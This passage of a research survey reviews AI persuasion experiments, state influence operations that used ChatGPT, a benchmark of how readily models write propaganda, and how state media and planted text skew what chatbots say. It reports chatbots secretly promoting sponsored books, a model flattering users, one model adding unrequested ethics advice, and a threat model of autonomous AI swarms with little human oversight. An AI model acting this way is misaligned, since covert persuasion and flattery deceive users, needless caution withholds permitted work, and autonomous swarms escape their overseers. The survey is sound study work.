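A shopping experiment comes closer to how people normally use chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, little more than the 20 per cent expected from random choice. With a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did. A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5 per cent, and the drop may be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the share fell to 40.7 per cent, but hardly anyone could work out which books it was promoting.

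Few people have strong feelings about a novel they haven't read, so this is weak evidence about an abortion debate. It is stronger evidence about questions on which people ask a chatbot for advice without a firm opinion. It also suggests that AI labels, which governments often propose as a remedy, may not make AI less persuasive. Chen and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

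### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the British researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments about opinions rated the same statements a second time, a median of ten months after their conversation. Among these people the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but the people who came back did not differ between the AI and human groups in ways that would explain the result.

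Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent remained after one month. In those by Chen and colleagues in the same year, 57 per cent remained after five weeks, and the effect of the video of the teacher lasted equally well. The studies used different people, issues and models, so their figures can't be combined into one curve, but together they suggest that much of the effect disappears in the first weeks and a small part lasts.

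The lasting part of the effect is evidence that the change was real, because someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer most of a year later. But 1.9 points is a small change, and the effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered participants another £1 after about four and a half months.

An operator who wants a result on a particular day would therefore do best to hold the conversations shortly before it. Someone trying to turn a country against an alliance over several years would have to keep talking to people. The researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. A second conversation might restore the first one's effect and add to it, or it might do little because people have little left to learn. The answer matters a great deal for AI companions and assistants, which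 people use every day, and much less for a foreign operator, who may struggle to get even one conversation with each person.

### Reach times effect

All these figures describe people who had the conversation. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have it:

*change in the population's average agreement = share of people reached × average effect on each*

The figures for reach in this example are invented. Suppose a state gets 5 per cent of a rival's adults to have one conversation like those in the British experiments, and they respond as the participants did. Average agreement with the state's message among all the rival's adults immediately rises by about 0.65 points (0.05 × 12.9). Ten months later, about 0.1 points of that rise remain (0.05 × 1.9). If the state reaches 60 per cent of adults, the rise is about 7.7 points at first and 1.1 points after ten months.

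These figures are points on an agreement scale. A rise in average agreement from 50 to 57.7 doesn't mean that 7.7 per cent of people have changed sides, and even fewer may vote differently, since people choose parties for many reasons. The calculation also assumes that people who are persuaded don't influence anyone else and that nobody argues back.

In this illustration, doubling the AI's persuasiveness while still reaching 5 per cent of people would raise the immediate effect from 0.65 to 1.3 points. Reaching 60 per cent of people with its original persuasiveness would multiply the effect by 12. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that online content typically varies more in reach than in persuasiveness. The most widely seen items often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary ones, but the most persuasive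 items are rarely even tens of times as persuasive.

Reaching people is also the main expense. In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they thought campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. A state could easily afford to pay people to talk to a chatbot, as the experiments did. At about £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, so paying 2.5 million people would cost about £7 million. But the scheme would be almost impossible to keep secret, and most people would probably never sign up.

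Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still read little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. Their forecast is about people's habits rather than AI's persuasive skill, and AI assistants could change those habits.

### What carries over to real life

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers from online panels. The AI's lead over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the British researchers examined, so it does not depend on one age group or political camp. People who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger might still react differently. The participants didn't seem reluctant. In 2025 they could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, but on average they went on for seven. However, they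 had already set the time aside, unlike a person scrolling through a phone on the bus.

During the conversation, participants also heard only one side, with no rival to point out what the AI had left out or got wrong. In a real contest, people may hear the opposing arguments the same evening, and the effects might shrink, as they seem to in American elections once voters know both sides' arguments. The experiments most closely resemble a censored country or a private chat, where nobody challenges what the AI says.

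Most of the tests used text, but in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people in Britain speak aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, most of them about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model which side to hold, but didn't tell it to persuade. Opinions moved towards the model's side, by about one point on an 11-point scale when it held that feminism had not gone far enough and 0.4 points when it held that feminism had gone too far. They also moved slightly in the feminist direction when the researchers gave the model no side. The model flattered people in nearly every conversation, which made them like it and find it convincing, but the flattery had no relation to whether they changed their minds. AI can therefore persuade people by voice too, but the experiment had no group that typed, so it can't show whether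 voice works better than text.

The human persuaders were also strangers. A friend, a doctor or a local politician already has the trust that a canvasser must earn in a few minutes, and may still do better than an AI. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about how AI compares with hired persuaders than about how it compares with all humans.

### What carries over to stronger AI

The British researchers finished their main experiments in May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points to its effect. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the last stage, were 3.5 points apart, so how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size. The researchers also trained a small Llama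 model, which can run on a laptop, to pick persuasive replies. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, catching up with a much larger commercial model. A government without the best AI could do the same in private.

The estimates of how much AI changes people's minds come from models far below superintelligence, and extending them to superintelligence would be a guess. The result with the slowed-down AI gives one reason to expect diminishing returns. If AI's current lead comes from the volume of facts, it must stop growing when people can't read any faster. In a typical conversation the AI sent around 1,800 words, which takes about seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace. That is half the time available, so the AI could present more facts, but not ten times as many.

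A stronger system would then have to gain by choosing better arguments, and there are signs that it could. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, changing a few lines of instructions nearly doubled GPT-5's effect, so models don't always find their best approach on their own. A superintelligence might find the best approach for each person every time, and also get its facts right. It could also persuade in ways that a short chat between strangers doesn't allow, above all by using the trust of someone who has relied on its advice for years.

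## What states have achieved with AI in real influence operations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to talk with an AI. A government running a covert campaign has to find its own audience, which can scroll past. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI let operators write more and translate better but did not help them reach people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Since then, operators in Russia and Iran have placed stories in real news outlets, and a member of the European Parliament has responded to one Russian hoax.

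### How far an operation travels

Outsiders can rarely find out what an operator wanted or whom it convinced. *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, therefore proposes judging operations by how far their material spreads, which anyone can observe. OpenAI uses his scale in its reports.

| Category | How far the material travels |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
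| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The scale does not measure belief. A story that a senator repeats reaches Category Five even if no listener believes it, while a campaign that changed the minds of ten thousand people in one online forum would stay in Category One.

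In May 2024 OpenAI published its first five cases of influence operations that used its models, which came from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*, none rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from one to six.

### Russia

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia and Iran, and rated the Russian operation Category Five. This was the highest rating it had ever given an operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

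The rating rests on a hoax in Peru. According to KJZZ, the operators told their superiors they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Before and during the Second World War, Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the school events took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. If Poland had adopted the ban, the hoax would have reached Category Six.

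The same operators ran a front think tank called the Social Research Center. They hired people in Latin America to interview regional experts and write reports for its website. These employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), they seem to have produced most of the centre's original content. The operators also claimed to have spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia, but OpenAI could not confirm this claim.

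The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also generated some fake material with AI, but this was a minority of their work. Much of the campaign resembled the methods of Soviet intelligence officers, who also planted stories in distant newspapers and waited for others to repeat them.

AI did more of the work for the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community in Israel that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations found that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, and none had heard of it. The writer, who once ran the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, thinks AI is speeding up such operations but not wholly transforming them. The institute's reach was modest. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three, and the Telegram channels that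 carried its material had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

### Iran

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write the emails that pitched them to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, with more appearing after war broke out between the United States and Iran. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21, under four of the names. Some outlets also promoted the articles on their own social media, which gave the operators access to the outlets' existing audiences. OpenAI put this part of the campaign in Category Four.

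That rating may be too high, because one of the personas posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not check posts before publication.

The operators also had ChatGPT write comments about the war in English and Persian. The comments that OpenAI found typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The same people, using the same AI, did better in their other effort because it had access to somebody else's readers.

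Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, nevertheless thinks AI did more than save the Iranians time. He told NPR that their articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to achieve this a few years ago. This is the best documented case of AI helping an operation to reach people, but it still depended on editors not checking their contributors' identities. One invented American's Instagram account was listed as based in Iran on its public transparency page.

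No one has proved that the Iranian state ordered the articles. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

### China

The most detailed account of what Chinese companies offer their government comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a firm that a research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and *The New York Times* reported on the documents in August 2025. According to China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese media and censorship, GoLaxy had collected data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders, and had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company claimed it could follow public debates and individual people's arguments, then produce propaganda to counter shifts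 in opinion.

These are a contractor's claims to its customers, so they are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell and what data it held, but not of whether its campaigns worked. After *The New York Times* contacted the company, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website, which suggests only that it preferred not to discuss that work.

Also in August 2025, the research firm Graphika described a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN while hiding their origin. The operators almost certainly used AI to summarise the articles and translate them into French, Spanish and Vietnamese, and to make logos and text for young people on several continents. The accounts attracted no genuine, unpaid attention, although the network bought advertisements on Facebook and some of its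 posts appeared among the top search results on X. The operation would probably fall in Category Two at most. Graphika thought the operators were very likely in China but could not link them to the government or any other organisation.

In the campaigns OpenAI reported in 2026, Chinese operators tried more methods without much more success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, described one group of accounts that wrote about American data centres and another that criticised US tariffs, and found no evidence that either had reached a meaningful audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described operators who used ChatGPT to write code that logged into accounts on several platforms and managed their interactions. They also created fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer who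 was already criticising the United States. This last method resembles the Iranian one because the influencer already had an audience.

In February OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". China therefore probably spends heavily on this work, even though its visible results abroad are small.

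### The United States

The United States has no known AI influence operation to assess, but its military has described the tools it wants. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025), an article in The Intercept, describes a document in which US Special Operations Command set out technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. The command wants AI agents "with specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". It argues that online debate moves too fast for military staff to keep up, and that a program could let them "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

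A spokesman for the command told Biddle that humans would oversee and make decisions about any AI system, and that the command's online operations do not target the American public. He didn't explain how humans would oversee agents that the command wants because humans are too slow.

The Pentagon has run covert social media campaigns without AI, including one against a Chinese vaccine. There may also be no documented American AI operation because American companies publish many of the reports on AI in influence operations and mostly write about America's rivals. Smaller governments get even less attention, although *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites a report on an X network that used AI to support Rwanda's government.

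### What AI changed in the work

Researchers have looked for traces of generative AI by comparing campaigns from before and after it became widely available. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared 1,063 posts by Russian trolls in 2016 with 132,923 posts about the election in 2024. Each set covered about seven hours around a presidential debate.

The researchers grouped posts with similar meanings and measured their shared wording with the Jaccard score, which is the number of words two posts have in common divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two ten-word posts that share five words score 5/15, or about 0.33. The average score within groups fell from 0.99 in 2016 to 0.27 in 2024. Over the same period, retweets fell from 40 per cent of posts to almost none, and original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent. In 2016, 91 per cent of posts appeared in the same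 second as at least one other, usually on an unrelated subject, compared with 8 per cent in an equally large sample from 2024.

This is what one would expect if operators had switched from copying text to generating it, but the study can't show that they did. The 2024 posts came from a general collection of election tweets, so most of them may be by ordinary people. One of the largest groups is about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which thousands of people would have described in their own words. Retweets are exact copies, so a collection with hardly any of them will have a lower Jaccard score whoever wrote the posts. Cho and Yoon warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause.

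DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news site, provides stronger evidence because researchers know almost to the day when it began using AI. Until September 2023 it copied stories word for word from a few partisan sites. Its operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, and they sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which mentioned that the article favoured Republicans and Trump. A second paper called *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023.

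After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered a wider mix of subjects, because it no longer needed sources that already had the right slant. AI could translate Russian state media and give ordinary news reports a cynical slant. It also scored incoming stories for importance. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, but the leaked notes make AI the most likely explanation.

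The paper has no figures on readership, so it can't show whether publishing more articles brought more readers. The articles served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper, so that it could carry more than a dozen invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress, which would put the operation in Category Five by Nimmo's definitions. The operation needed an invented story that people wanted to share, and AI made it cheap to create a convincing site to publish it on.

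### AI swarms

Special Operations Command's wish list resembles the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, in which agents with lasting identities adapt together with little human oversight. In such an operation, a human might set a goal, such as turning a country against a military base, and the system would create thousands of personas, each with a biography, a photograph and its own posting habits. Some would map who follows whom to find communities that might be receptive. Others would join those communities and spend weeks talking about football or rents in the local slang. When the base came up, each persona would argue against it in its own way, and the system would compare the replies, drop the messages that failed and pass on those that worked. The agents would check in with a central program occasionally but otherwise decide for themselves what to post.

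The aim is more to fake agreement than to win arguments. A crowd's combined judgement is reliable only if its members reach their views independently, and a dozen fake neighbours who each say the base is dangerous look like a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists with abuse that looks spontaneous, which could silence people without persuading anyone.

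Nobody has clearly observed a fully autonomous swarm running an influence operation at scale, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026. Its ladder of four levels makes the gap easier to see:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of accounts with distinct invented identities.
3. Agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
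4. Agents also revise their own intermediate goals.

DC Weekly is at the lowest level. Iran's seven journalists and the Chinese operation's fake immigrants are at the second, since humans apparently ran them throughout. Special Operations Command is asking for something like the third level.

The lack of sightings is weaker evidence than it seems that no swarms exist, because platforms mostly find coordinated accounts by their similar behaviour, and accounts in a good swarm would behave differently from one another. But a swarm would also have to get past limits on opening accounts and win followers among people who have never heard of its members. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* expects mixtures of humans and AI to come first, with real influencers, activists or emigrants choosing AI-written text and posting it under their own names. The Social Research Center already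 relied on real people who did not know whom they worked for. A much more capable AI could plausibly hire and manage such people itself, through ordinary emails and payments, and run a hundred fronts where the Russians ran one. This is a forecast, but it depends more on skill at organising than on any new ability to influence people.

Language also limits these operations. AI models are much weaker in many African languages than in English, so propaganda they write is more likely to contain mistakes that give it away. Systems that moderate content and detect fake accounts are also weaker in those languages, so an operator who hires a local editor to correct the text may evade them more easily than in English.

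### How readily models help

OpenAI could refuse the Chinese user because its model recognised the request, but many requests from propagandists look harmless. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight developers in July 2026. Each week its system reads about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and picks out 50 claims that would do harm if many people believed them. The researchers ask each model to write something that spreads each claim. They word the request in four ways, from a plain request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer or advocacy campaigner, and never mention propaganda. The scores exclude claims that a fact-check rates as true.

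A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3 per cent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. To check whether the safer models were just avoiding politics, the researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts and 50 well-documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government. The table gives the percentage of requests that selected models fulfilled.

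| Model | State propaganda claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku's score is partly due to general caution, because it adds unrequested advice about journalism ethics even to harmless posts. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote posts about most of the harmless facts but fewer than a quarter of the facts critical of China, on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The Ministral models invented damaging details in more than 60 per cent of their responses. For example, Ministral 8B added to one claim that somebody was "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

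State operators can try another model when one company refuses them, so the most compliant model matters more than the average one. Even Mistral's smallest model, which can run on an ordinary computer, fulfilled 88 per cent of the requests. GoLaxy has begun using DeepSeek's model. Refusals by the best American models therefore make propaganda somewhat worse and less convenient to produce, but don't prevent it. Quelle and colleagues tested only English, and they expect models to comply more often in other languages. They measured how often models complied, not whether anyone would believe the result.

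### Whether any of it changed minds

So far states have used AI to make covert campaigns cheaper and more fluent, but nobody has shown that any of them measurably shifted public opinion. Hardly anyone has been able to check, because that requires records of what particular people saw and what they thought before and after. The best study of this kind concerns an operation from before generative AI.

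In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. At least 32 million American users could have seen its posts in the eight months before the election.

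Ten per cent of the users in the study accounted for 98 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most users saw very little from them. In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user's feed contained no posts from Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

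Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how many Russian posts people received and changes in their positions on issues, their polarisation or their vote. The study was not an experiment, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect that would matter in a close election. It tracked which posts appeared in users' feeds, not which ones they read. It also did not cover Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. Schroeder and colleagues add that the Russian campaign also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, which questions about candidates might not detect.

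AI would remove some of the causes of this failure, because it could supply far more posts and aim them at undecided people. But with ten times as many Russian posts, the average user would still have seen only 40 a day, far fewer than from the news media, and platforms would have noticed the campaign more easily. The Peruvian hoax suggests that getting the news media to carry the story takes less effort.

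### Inflated reports and hidden operations

Much of what outsiders know about the success of influence operations comes from the operators themselves, who have good reason to exaggerate. Contractors want their contracts renewed, and officers want promotions. The officials who read their reports usually can't check what happened in, say, a school in Peru, and may not want to, since they have to justify the same budget to their own superiors.

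Operators' exaggeration is visible in ChatGPT because they use it to write their reports. According to CNA, the Russians asked it to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranians reported their social media impact with a calculation that OpenAI called deceptive. Exaggeration can fool investigators too. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) acknowledges that the company had put this Russian operation in Category Three partly because of partnerships that it later found were probably fictional. OpenAI took the Peruvian claim more seriously because newspapers confirmed parts of it.

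A government that believes such reports will overrate its own propaganda and may spend more on it. Its rivals may also overrate the threat when the documents leak. GoLaxy's papers deserve the same caution as the Russians' memos.

Other evidence suggests that the known operations understate what states can do, because investigators tend to find careless ones. In 2024 some operators posted ChatGPT's error messages, including the phrase "As an AI language model" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Shuts Down Influence Networks Using Its Tools in Russia, China*, 2024). OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". Linvill thinks the Russians in Latin America were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. A team that ran its own model on its own computers and paid a native speaker to read the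 output would leave none of these traces. Nimmo acknowledged in 2024 that other groups were probably using AI unnoticed, and warned that operations that had failed for years could suddenly gain an audience.

A hidden operation that swayed millions of people in public would be hard to miss for long, because success attracts attention. Hidden operations that don't need a large audience are more worrying. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that Nimmo's scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but is limited when wide exposure isn't the goal. A fake consultant who wins the confidence of three members of a parliamentary committee, or a network of websites that plants claims in chatbots' answers, might never leave Category One. A more capable AI would be especially useful for the consultant's job, which takes patience, expertise and a good memory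 for what each person has said, and leaves few public traces for investigators.

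## Who can steer what chatbots tell people

Millions of people already ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek about politics, so a state can influence them through chatbots without inventing journalists or building its own audience. The answers depend on the text a model learned from, the further training and instructions its developer gave it, the web pages it looks up, and the rules governments impose on the developer. Each of these gives somebody a way to change what people are told.

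### State media in the training data

Developers train language models on web text, and governments publish a good deal of it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies, five of them about China, to investigate whether this affects what chatbots say. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call these articles state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or curates.

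They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of web text. It contains about 190 million documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The share was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the leader or institution, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

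Documents that match state text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. This exaggerates the difference, because it counts state text wherever anyone copied it but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what these companies' models had memorised. They gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore almost certainly trained on state media text, though this alone doesn't show that the training changed their answers.

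To test that, the researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on three different sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and ordinary web text. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and another AI judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer won almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half if the training had made no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

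This is the only one of the six studies that shows causation, because the researchers changed the training data. But their set-up exaggerates how much state media could influence a commercial model. The state articles came near the end of training, when data affects a model most, and were in a language the model barely knew. The study therefore doesn't show how many articles a government would have to publish to change ChatGPT's answers.

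The remaining studies looked for the same slant in commercial models. A model draws more on Chinese text when it is asked a question in Chinese, so state media should affect its Chinese answers most. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When an AI judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. It rated the Chinese answer more favourable 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o.

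The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. In one collection of ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests in Chinese were for text such as school essays and work documents. People who hand in such text pass on any slant in it under their own names.

In the last study, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. They asked four models about each country's politics in English and in the local language, and took press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

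The comparisons between languages and between countries are correlations. People writing in Chinese may praise China more than people writing in English for reasons unrelated to the Publicity Department. Countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they put online. To check whether models are just more polite about every government in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in all these languages. The pattern disappeared, which ruled out that explanation. They accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six.

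*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, argues that state media's influence on chatbots has so far been unintended. It reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to change the models' answers, but predicts that they will try. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, a commentary on the study, Hendrix (2026) concludes more bluntly that authoritarian governments are already getting a return on their spending on state media.

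### Newer models and the same slant

By the time *Nature* published the article, companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on a companion website, reports that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six AI models judged the answers. The researchers left out questions that a model had refused to answer, which were almost a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they repeated the cross-country comparison with GPT-5.5, the link with press freedom remained.

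Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, according to the site's *Memorization Evidence* page. Part of this increase may come from changes in the method, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write longer replies, but kept the older models' original replies. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within each model is sounder, and the newer models still did better on state phrases than on ordinary ones.

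Two years of progress in AI therefore haven't removed the slant. A superintelligence could presumably recognise a scripted article and discount it, but it might not do so unless its developer trained it to. Developers could also hide the slant without removing it, for example by having a chatbot translate every question into English before answering. The gap between languages would then disappear, and outsiders would lose their best way of detecting the influence.

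Authoritarian governments have a built-in advantage in training data. State outlets rarely charge readers, while independent newspapers put up paywalls, and some, such as *The New York Times*, are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training sets. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have most influence when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases, and write in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. Institutions other than governments also fit this description, and the researchers found signs of a similar effect from public health agencies' vaccination schedules.

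The slant can also cross borders. In the Llama experiment, the model was trained on scripted news in simplified Chinese. Among answers not written in simplified Chinese, the training had its largest effect on those in traditional Chinese, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use. If commercial models behave the same way, articles that Beijing commissioned for its own citizens could influence what a chatbot tells a Taiwanese student about Beijing.

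### The developer's own changes

After training a model on web text, its developer trains it further to answer in a particular style and refuse some requests. The developer also writes instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives with each user's question, and may add filters that block certain answers. The system prompt is the quickest of these to change, because an employee can rewrite it in minutes and affect every later conversation.

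In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to the software behind Grok's replies. A year earlier Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people, after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Users caught both problems quickly because the results were bizarre. They would have much more trouble noticing a chatbot that was accurate on everything except one border dispute, where it consistently left out one side's best argument. Shoppers in the e-book experiment had the same trouble noticing hidden promotions.

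The causes are harder to separate for DeepSeek. Waight and colleagues found that its R1 model gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. The later V4 Pro model shows only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers, because the English ones already describe China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The researchers estimate that the odds of it giving the more favourable answer are about 40 times those of the average model. If Chinese web text were the only cause, the English answers should be noticeably less favourable than the Chinese ones. Deliberate training by the company, or pressure from regulators, probably accounts for much of the rest, but only DeepSeek knows how much.

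### Planting text for chatbots to find

A government with no influence over the developer can still try LLM grooming, which means planting text for chatbots to pick up. The best-known suspected case is the Moscow-based Pravda network. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, all copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. That is more than the number of state-coordinated documents that Waight and colleagues found in the Chinese part of CulturaX.

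The American Sunlight Project, the research group that coined the term, was careful about the network's motive. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots, and nobody has published an order from Moscow to do so.

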